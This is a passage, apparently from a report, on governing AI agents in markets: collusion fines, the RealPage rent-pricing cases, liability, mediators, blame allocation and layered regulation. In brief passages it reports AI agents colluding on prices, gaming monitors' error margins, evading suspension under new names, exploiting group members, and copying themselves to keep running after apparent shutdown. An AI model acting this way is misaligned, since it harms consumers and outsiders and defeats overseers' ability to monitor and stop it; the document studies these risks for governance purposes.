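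Fines like these deter collusion only if they are large enough and the monitor catches it often enough. Each of the two petrol stations earns 3 a week when both keep prices high, instead of 1, so colluding is worth 2 a week to each. A fine of 35% of profit is 1.05, so a station would still gain by colluding even if it were fined every week. A 75% fine is 2.25, which is enough to deter collusion if the monitor never misses it. A 100% fine is 3, which is enough even if the monitor misses up to a third of cases.

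The firms in the experiment mostly learned the rules by breaking them. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It measured collusion by much the same signs that triggered its fines, so firms could have improved their scores by spreading production across both products while keeping prices up. The results don't include what buyers gained or lost, and the drop in profit partly reflects the fines. The firms also received notices every round advising them how to return to good standing, and these may have helped as much as the fines.

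Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, distinguishes penalising a forbidden action from making it impossible. Making it impossible is sometimes the better option for a platform. For example, a freight platform could refuse to book a third night run, and would then not need a fine. But Ghoroghi points out that checking requests one at a time encourages agents to race for shared capacity. The first two requests would take both places even if later ones were worth more, so the platform might also need tradable permits.

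The operator must also decide who can change the cap. Ghoroghi, adapting an idea from Buchanan and the economist Gordon Tullock, argues that a rule should be hard to amend when the worst harm those present could do to those absent by changing it is greater than the worst harm from keeping it. If the platform's members could raise the cap to six by majority vote, they would gain 16 a week and the households would lose 32. That seems a good reason not to let the members change the cap.

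These measures work only if agents can be told apart. Otherwise, an agent suspended under one name can come back under another. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared systems for linking an agent to the person or company behind it, certifying its properties, reporting incidents and reversing its actions. If the false tip on the Philadelphia police website had carried an identifier, the police could have known at once that software had sent it. Reversal works better for payments than for trucks, because lost sleep can't be restored.

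The platform operator has its own interests. A freight platform that charges a fee per run earns three times as much when six trucks run instead of two. In the largest legal case about pricing software, the platform earned its money from landlords, and the third parties were renters.

### Pricing software and competition law

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US government and several states sued it, and in January 2025 they added six large property managers as defendants. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, requires proof of an agreement. The government argued that the software licences were such an agreement, so it did not have to show that the landlords had met and fixed rents.

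The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) sets out the case against one of the managers, Willow Bridge, which runs more than 240,000 homes. It argues that landlords agreed to give RealPage confidential daily data, such as the rents in newly signed leases, knowing that RealPage would use the data to price competitors' flats. By adopting the software, they also agreed with RealPage to align their pricing, understanding the likely effect. Each landlord made a deal only with RealPage, but together the deals reduced competition for tenants.

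Newsday notes that landlords didn't have to follow RealPage's recommendations. RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying damages. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that any confidential data the company uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. The company must also remove features that limited price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor.

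Willow Bridge's own settlement, filed in July 2026, sets a stricter rule but allows an exception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) bars the company from using any software that draws on competitors' confidential data, even old data used in training. A later paragraph, however, lets it use any product that complies with RealPage's settlement, so it could go back to software trained on last year's confidential rents. The document still treated court approval of RealPage's settlement as a future event.

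The other cases are at different stages:

- In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.
- The landlord LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million, as MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports.
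- States still suing RealPage deny that the federal settlement disposes of their claims (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes the dispute).
- In Washington, D.C., a judge cancelled the March 2027 date for the city's jury trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

The law firm Taft concluded in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords could carry on mostly as before. Taft was assessing only the federal settlement, and the $360 million paid is a reason to doubt that so little will change. Still, the federal remedy targets confidential data. The sellers in Lee's experiment had no confidential data about one another, only public prices, and many still charged well above the competitive level.

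Existing American law is hard to apply when each seller chooses its own pricing software and the software responds to public prices, because there may be no agreement for a court to find. Even using the same software doesn't always make sellers liable. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing product but were not pooling confidential data through it.

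California and New York have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids businesses to conspire by using a shared pricing method that draws on competitors' data, and forbids anyone to coerce others into adopting the prices such a method produces. The law also makes suing easier, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. They still have to show a conspiracy or coercion, so sellers whose separate agents drift to high prices are probably not liable under it.

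New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes but doesn't require proof that landlords conspired. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and processes data from two or more landlords. As passed, it didn't distinguish between confidential and public data. It therefore covers more harmful pricing than the federal settlement does, and presumably some harmless market research. A separate New York law requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

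In the European Union, competition law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their online discounts at 3%. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's direction, so the firm is responsible for what the algorithm does. But firms may still adapt independently to their competitors, which leaves much the same gap as in America. The EU's AI Act does little to fill this gap, since its list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not petrol or rent.

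### Who is liable for an agent's deal

Software can't own money or be sued, so any liability falls on the people and companies behind it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. The shipper therefore can't escape a truck contract because its agent made it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal dismissed Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and made the airline compensate a customer the chatbot had misled. A California law in force since 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

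These rules mainly settle who is responsible for what the agent does. They don't give the households any claim they wouldn't have had if two humans had signed the contract. The households have to show a separate wrong, such as nuisance or negligence, and their legal position is different against each company.

| Whom the households might sue | Possible ground | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
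| The carrier | Its trucks cause the noise | Night driving on a public road is usually lawful |
| The shipper | It ordered the runs, or failed to supervise its agent | It hired an independent company to do the driving |
| The agent's developer | The software was defective | The agent did what its principal wanted |
| The platform | It booked a run its own rules forbade | It may owe the households no duty |

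If several parties are liable, their shares have to add up to the harm, because charging both the shipper and the carrier for all of it would stop the trucks. How the court splits the 8 per run between those two hardly matters, because they can redistribute it through the price of haulage.

A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. People injured by a defective agent won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not overpaid rent, and it would cover lost sleep only if it became a medically recognised injury. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

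### Mediators

A mediator proposes or carries out a deal that agents might otherwise miss. It has less power than a regulator, since the agents can usually refuse, but it may know more because they can tell it things they would hide from each other.

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should step in even earlier, when people choose which agents to use. They used data on bargaining between 13 language models to calculate which model each of two self-interested users would pick. Limiting the choice to certain Gemini models would raise the users' combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending a pair of models, with vouchers for users who both follow the advice, would raise it by about 30%, and the vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original payoff.

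These are predictions about rational users rather than results from real ones, and the models are now old. The first remedy could also backfire if the platform left one outdated Gemini model on the menu, because both users might choose it and end up worse off than with no mediator.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also describe promises of payment that work without anyone having to pay. Such a promise could help the two café owners, Alma and Bruno, who each agree not to buy from a competing roaster in return for a token sum because each expects the other to sign. A mediator could promise 1 to any café that refuses while the other signs. If the token sum is less than 1, each owner then does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Both refuse, the new roaster opens and the mediator pays nothing. The promise fails if the old roaster offers Alma slightly more than 10, because she then does better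 by signing.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) show why agents might need a mediator. They had ten language models trade and bargain while varying how much each agent knew about the other side's values. More information often made the outcomes worse. When two copies of GPT-6 Sol knew each other's exact values and not just which goods the other preferred, their combined gains from trade fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum, because they made more offers that gave the proposer a larger share of a smaller total. Claude Sonnet 5's gains rose from 72% to 86%. In auctions, full information cut Claude Opus 5.5's result from 95% to 64%, as sellers asked for more and buyers offered less until good trades fell through. But when the exact values went to a mediator that proposed the trade with the highest total gain, which either agent could refuse, the results were close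 to the maximum.

People seem to welcome this kind of help. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web address. In half of the experiment, a language model interviewed each side privately after they had agreed, then proposed a revised contract that took effect only if both accepted. The timing helps because a buyer in a hurry hides the deadline while the price is open, but has little reason to hide it once the price is fixed.

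Both sides accepted the mediator's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In 73 of the 75, the proposal kept the price the same. The proposals also added terms that people had mostly forgotten, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Average satisfaction was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for people who had no mediator. Some of that difference may come from the attention of being interviewed, which the group without a mediator didn't get. Nobody measured whether the added terms were useful in practice.

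All of these measures count only outcomes for the parties. Suppose the shipper hides how urgent its freight is, the carrier hides how cheaply it can drive at night, and they agree on only two runs. A mediator interviews both, finds the gains they missed, and proposes six runs at a price that leaves each of them 8 better off. Both accept, and the households, who unlike the parties have no veto, lose another 32. RealPage's software played a similar role among landlords. It collected information they wouldn't have told one another and turned it into recommendations.

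Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise that mediation can hurt outsiders, such as companies whose tools the mediator discourages. They suggest including those affected as players in the model. This changes which outcomes the mediator seeks, but not which ones the parties will accept. A mediator that gave full weight to the households' interests would want to move the companies from six runs to two, but the companies would refuse because they would lose 16. The mediator would need money to offer them or the authority to impose the change.

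The mediator could still choose among deals that the companies like equally well. Suppose another road takes no longer and passes only four houses. Sending the six trucks that way would leave the companies no worse off and cut the total harm from 48 to 19.2, so a mediator that counted every household would propose it, and the companies would have no reason to object. The ten households on the original road would sleep again, but each of the four on the other road would lose 4.8 a week. Unless the mediator had looked for those four, they would not learn of the arrangement until the trucks arrived.

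## Whom a mechanism must represent and what it must observe

A mediator that moves the trucks to another road can't account for the losses of four households if it has no information about them. Norms, taxes and caps have the same limitation. The designer of any of these mechanisms has to decide who represents people outside the deal, how to value those people's losses, how to divide responsibility among many agents, and how to tell one agent from another.

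### Speaking for people who are absent

When many people each lose a little, American courts can let a few of them sue on behalf of all. Such a class action would spare each household from hiring a lawyer to recover 1.6. But most people take little part in cases brought in their name. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, examined 149 settlements. In the median case, 9% of those entitled to money claimed it, according to *Take Notice*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2019), notes that the shares who opted out or objected were each 0.01% or less. The members may have been content, or they may not have read the notice.

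Low claim rates weaken deterrence if the defendant pays only what people claim. Suppose the shipper and the carrier owe 0.8 per run to each household that files a claim, and 9% of households do. Damages then cost the companies an average of 0.72 per run, instead of the 8 they would owe if every household filed. Even the sixth run earns them 1, so they keep all six. A fixed total payment would avoid this, regardless of who received the money.

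People who aren't born yet can't join a class action, so several countries have appointed officials to speak for them. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations but abolished the post. FDSD, a foundation concerned with democracy and sustainability, cites a study that attributes this to the cost and to legislators' feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations could suspend official decisions that endangered the environment, but since 2012 the holder has been a deputy who needs the general ombudsman's approval to act. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* compares these bodies with others in Singapore, Finland, Scotland and Wales, and examines why some declined. One reason seems to be that an official has to block some decisions to protect future people, but blocking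 many annoys the legislators who can abolish the post, and future people can't vote to save it.

AI agents could be an inexpensive way to represent absent people if they could predict what those people would say. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, found it feasible to fine-tune language models to express particular people's preferences in a search for consensus. Such an agent is a delegate, meaning that it expresses its principal's stated preferences. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) argues that researchers should also consider trustees, which serve people's interests even where these differ from their stated preferences. For example, a trustee might still request less noise for a household that has given up complaining about it, when a delegate might request nothing.

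A trustee can also be wrong about what is good for people. *Habermolt* (2026) holds that people should write their own input and be able to inspect and correct what an agent says on their behalf. The households can't do that until somebody tells them about the contract, and unborn people can't do it at all.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried a more modest approach with 19 students who were discussing how to make their campus sustainable. A language model followed the discussion, invented people whom the students' proposals might affect, such as the owner of a small local business, and wrote objections those people might raise. Students said the objections included points they had missed, and some added questions about small businesses to their list for an expert panel. But one student warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

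*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) gives some evidence for that worry. In the study, groups of five AI agents discussed topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies, and their opening views were only about a third as varied as the human participants' views. In a small pilot, giving the agents profiles based on real participants' answers made their views more varied than people's, but discussion still affected them differently. People moved closer together mainly on what to do, while the agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about what to do. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. But if ten copies of one model speak for ten households, the copy speaking for the household with the lightest sleeper may express much the same views as the others.

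A fixed limit can protect absent people without anyone representing them. Ghoroghi imagines AI agents negotiating over an office building's air conditioning on a hot afternoon. The tenants' agent may accept 27°C instead of 26°C in return for payment, but no agent may agree to exceed 28°C, because some occupants are especially vulnerable to heat and aren't part of the negotiation. Someone still has to set that limit, which Ghoroghi calls a political choice.

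Researchers could test AI representatives fairly directly by having an agent speak for people who are easy to reach but haven't heard about a proposal, then telling those people about it and comparing their answers with the agent's. They can't run this test for future people.

### Putting a price on a harm that nobody trades

A tax of 8 per run is right only if each run costs each household 0.8. Economists have three main ways to estimate that cost, and each has a known weakness.

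One way to estimate the harm from truck noise is to compare rents. If flats on the truck route cost 4.8 a week less than similar flats on a quiet road, and six trucks pass each week, tenants are treating each truck as a loss of 0.8. But people who don't mind noise are more likely to move in, so the difference may understate the loss to those who lived there before the trucks came. If tenants don't find out about the trucks until they have signed a lease, the rents won't reflect the noise at all.

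Another way to estimate the harm is to look at what people spend to protect themselves. A household that pays 1 a week for windows that halve the noise must value the improvement at 1 or more. It might have been willing to pay 2.4, so spending gives only a minimum estimate of that value.

The third method is to ask people, which is often the only option for losses such as the extinction of a species they will never see. Their answers can be insensitive to the size of the harm. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. But in 1993, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, a US government panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could give courts a reasonable starting point. It recommended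 asking people how they would vote on a programme with a stated cost.

People may exaggerate if their answers will determine a tax or a payment, but harm can also go unreported. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when language models summarise what agents report about one another, they tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Ghoroghi points out that failed negotiations usually leave no record, because landlords and contractors have little reason to log unsuccessful offers. He suggests making such records a condition of a subsidy, while promising not to use them to punish individuals. Without that promise, people would have another reason to hide failed negotiations.

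Even an accurate meter can mislead once agents know its margin of error. In Ghoroghi's building, the system predicts temperatures to within 1.2°C and rejects any plan that might exceed 28°C. It rejects a plan with a predicted peak of 27.5°C, because the true peak could be 28.7°C, but accepts a revised plan with a predicted peak of 26.7°C, because the true peak could be at most 27.9°C. One such plan is harmless, but agents that always aim just below the limit will find where the predictions are least accurate. Ghoroghi proposes limiting how often agents can resubmit a plan and penalising those whose measured results are repeatedly worse than predicted.

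The regulator could get a good estimate for the truck route by running an experiment. For a few months, it could vary the number of trucks at random and measure how well people sleep. It could also make households take-it-or-leave-it offers of random sums to accept a noisy night. A household has no reason to lie if its answer can't affect later offers or the tax.

### Dividing responsibility among 100 agents

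Sometimes no agent does measurable harm alone. Suppose 100 shippers' agents each send one truck along the road on the same day, while everyone is awake. The first 59 trucks do no damage, but vibration from the sixtieth cracks a water main, which floods the houses and causes damage of 1,200. The remaining 40 trucks add no damage, and nobody recorded the order in which the trucks passed.

Under a common legal test, a defendant is liable only if the damage would not have happened without their action. Without any one of the trucks, the other 99 would still have cracked the pipe, so no shipper is liable and the households get nothing. That result can't be right. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. We would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first.

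*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) discusses a similar case, in which any 10 of 100 fishermen can wipe out the fish in a lake. If each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, each is almost blameless when judged alone. The paper therefore judges the group first, and blames it more the more easily it could have coordinated. Fishermen with no common language would deserve little blame. By this standard, freight agents on a shared platform would deserve considerable blame, because a running count of the day's bookings would have been enough to prevent the damage.

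They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. As *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, it is the average of what each participant adds. For the water main, the calculation works like this:

1. Put the shippers in a random order and add their trucks one shipper at a time.
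2. Charge the whole 1,200 to the shipper that brings the total to 60.
3. Average each shipper's charge over all possible orders.

When each shipper has one truck, each truck is equally likely to be the sixtieth, so each shipper owes 12. Dividing the damage equally or in proportion to the number of trucks gives the same amount.

The rules differ if one of the 100 shippers sends 21 trucks and the other 99 send one each, making 120 trucks in all.

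| Rule | Each small shipper owes | Large shipper owes | Large shipper owes if it books under 21 names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 12 | 12 | 210 |
| Proportional to trucks | 10 | 210 | 210 |
| Shapley value | 9.58 | 252 | 210 |

Equal shares seem unfair to the small shippers. *Responsibility and blame* acknowledges a similar problem with its measure, which assigns two polluters equal responsibility even though the one who dumped 900 pounds intuitively seems more to blame.

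The proportional rule and the Shapley value both charge each shipper according to its probability of being responsible for the decisive truck. The proportional rule treats the trucks as passing in random order, so the large shipper would own the sixtieth in 21 cases out of 120, or 17.5%. The Shapley value instead puts the shippers in random order, each with all its trucks together, and the large one would then bring the total to 60 in 21 cases out of 100.

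Friedenberg and Halpern favour the Shapley value because no other rule meets three conditions: it assigns all the blame, it ignores the agents' names, and it never blames an agent less for contributing more to the blame of every group it could join. The rule can still give odd results. If 10 trucks were enough to crack the pipe, the large shipper could have cracked it alone, but the Shapley value would charge it only 120 because, when shippers are added in random order, the small ones often reach 10 trucks before the large one is added.

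*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises another objection, that the agents contributing most to a shared task may end up with most of the blame. The calculation also gets harder as the number of agents grows. *MACIE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining how groups of agents behave, notes that an exact answer requires checking every possible group. For 100 agents that is about 10³⁰ groups, so complicated cases require an estimate from a random sample.

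Dividing damage fairly doesn't always prevent it. In the earlier example, 100 shippers have one truck each. If each truck earns its shipper 15 and all 100 go, each shipper pays 12 and keeps 3, so none wants to withdraw, and the total gain is 1,500 − 1,200 = 300. With only 59 trucks, the pipe would hold and the total gain would be 885. That outcome would also last, because a sixtieth shipper would owe 20, more than a truck earns. Nothing in the division rule leads the shippers to that outcome, but a cap of 59 trucks would.

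Fair shares may also leave the victims undercompensated if some of the shippers have disappeared. Under joint and several liability, the households could recover the full 1,200 from any one shipper, which would then have to pursue the others. The philosopher David Cooper doubted that a group's blame can always be divided, comparing it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination and not from a measurable amount of each ingredient. A court still has to name a figure, and the proportional rule has the practical advantage that a shipper can't change what it owes by using more names or fewer. Under the Shapley value the large shipper saves 42 by splitting its bookings, and under equal shares two small shippers can roughly halve their bill by booking as one. An experiment could show how much AI agents exploit these loopholes by giving the same agents each rule in turn and letting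 them choose how many names to use.

### Agents that copy, rename or relocate

One person can easily run many agents. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. Any system that counts agents, whether for votes, complaints or recommendations, would give people who run many agents far more influence than someone with one.

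New names also undermine exclusion. If a shipper and carrier that break the norm of two night runs can return immediately under a new name, exclusion costs them only the price of that name. If others catch them one week in four, the price must be at least 64 to offset the extra 16 they gain each week. The platform could charge this as a deposit and eventually refund it to honest newcomers, though small carriers might struggle to find the cash.

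Like Alan Chan and colleagues, Reid and colleagues want to tie every agent to the person or organisation behind it. They would also give each person at most one basic credential. The technical standards exist, but nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but there is no equivalent issuer for agents that people run on their own computers. Credentials are also hard to withdraw. The usual solution is to make them expire quickly, but this doesn't suit agents that run for months. Reid and colleagues also describe how agents could copy themselves and keep running after their owner believes it has shut them down. Fining the owner may then do nothing to stop the copies.

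Agents can also leave for a platform with weaker rules. On the truck route, the companies earn 20 a week under a cap of two runs, 4 under a tax of 8, and 36 on a platform with neither. If the regulated platform offers other benefits worth 20 a week, such as secure payment, the companies will stay under the cap but leave under the tax. Both policies result in two runs if the companies stay, so a platform operator worried about losing business has a reason to choose the cap.

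Rules are harder to escape when they apply where the harm happens. For example, companies can't avoid a camera that counts their trucks on the road, whichever platform they use. For rents and petrol prices, the harm happens where the customers live, not where the software runs.

No one seems to know how often suspended agents return under other names. A platform could find out by tracking payment details and behaviour after each suspension, and by testing deposits of different sizes.

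### When norms or central rules work better

Decentralised norms and central rules have different weaknesses, and four conditions largely determine which matter more.

| Condition | Favours norms | Favours central rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who suffers the harm | Members of the group | Outsiders |
| Who has the information | People on the spot | A body that can measure or combine records |
| How fast behaviour changes | Faster than officials can respond | Slowly enough for rules to stay relevant |
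| What a mistaken enforcer does | Harm that would spread if one authority got it wrong | Harm that would spread if peers accused each other falsely |

The most important condition is probably who suffers the harm. The freight companies don't have to live alongside their victims the way the ranchers in Shasta County did.

**Information.** Neighbours knew whose cow had been in whose field, but people living downwind of a coal plant couldn't tell which chimney had made them ill. Continuous monitors could at least show how much each plant emitted. On the truck route, the information is divided between the households, who know how they sleep, the companies, who know what the freight is worth, and the platform, which has records of which trucks went where.

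The American cap on sulphur dioxide stayed unchanged long after evidence showed it was too loose, whereas a forbidden trick could spread widely among Vaid's coding agents within three rounds. A platform operator can respond that quickly but a legislature can't, so speed is an argument against slow lawmaking more than against central rules in general.

**Mistakes.** Suppose 100 roads like this one each need a limit, and whoever sets it has a one-in-ten chance of mistakenly allowing six runs, a loss to society of 16. If each road sets its own limit, about ten will get it wrong, for a total loss of about 160. If a single regulator sets them all, the expected loss is the same, but there is a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,600. Separate decisions also leave about 90 well-run roads for the others to copy. But peers can be worse than an official if they gain from false accusations, as they did when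 Ye and Steinhardt let any report remove an agent.

Ghoroghi observes that a meter can record the damage when an authority wrongly allows an action, but when the authority wrongly refuses one, nobody can measure what the action would have done. An enforcer that learns only from recorded damage will therefore tend to become too strict.

By this reasoning, the trucks need a central rule, mainly because the victims are outsiders. The evidence for AI agents is still indirect. Ye and Steinhardt compared ways for agents to report one another, and *Institutional AI* compared fines with a written ban. A better test would apply peer reporting and central fines to the same agents, with the same budget, and measure the losses to people outside the group.

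### Several layers of authority

In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described metropolitan areas with many independent public authorities as "polycentric" political systems. Elinor Ostrom later developed polycentric governance as an alternative to relying on the state or the market alone.

The main argument for it is that different harms have different boundaries. If the alternative road had four houses instead of ten, and each street could refuse night trucks, both might do so, and society would gain nothing. A city council responsible for both streets would do better to allow four runs past the four houses. The companies would gain 32, the four households would lose 12.8, and the council could make the companies compensate the households. A national government is better placed to set noise standards for tyres, since carriers won't buy different tyres for each city.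 Only the residents can say whether a truck at eleven is better than one at three.

Another argument is that people can leave an authority that treats them badly. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) examines this with groups of agents that share a fixed cost of 1 per round and let a leader decide for them. The leader can take 0.4 a round from any member, who then leaves at the end of a five-round term. When a member leaves, the leader's share of the cost rises from 1/3 to 1/2 in a group of three, but only from 1/10 to 1/9 in a group of ten. In the paper's main example, the threat of leaving deters leaders from taking from members in groups of up to seven, provided nobody replaces the member who left. Thirty agents would therefore need at least five groups. Groups of two save their members too little to be worth joining.

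In simulations with 30 agents using GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, several groups formed, but this didn't stop leaders from exploiting members. After the first term, group members were exploited 42% of the time in runs that began with independent agents and 53% of the time in runs that began with one large group. In the latter runs, leaders took more than the entire gain from sharing costs, so members did worse on average than they would have alone. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also asked a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, what it would do in the same situations. Sol chose new exploitation in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna, and its explanations more often relied on replacements arriving soon.

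Leaving is even less use to third parties, who never joined. A household can escape the trucks only by moving house.

The strongest objection to layers is that each authority may leave the work to the others. Suppose a platform, a council and a national agency would each catch half of all illegal truck runs if working alone. If all three kept up that effort independently, they would miss only one run in eight. But if each relaxes because the others are watching and catches only 20%, together they catch 49%, slightly fewer than one authority working alone would. It may then be hard to say which of the three is to blame for the missed runs, which is known as the problem of many hands.

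Reid and colleagues describe a related gap for AI agents. When a failure spreads across several platforms, no operator can stop it alone, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's business. Layered enforcement might work better if the law made one layer answerable for each kind of harm, even when others did part of the enforcement. For the trucks, that layer would probably be the city council, because it is the smallest authority responsible for both roads. The council would have a reason to check on the platform and the national agency if it had to compensate households for every illegal run they missed.
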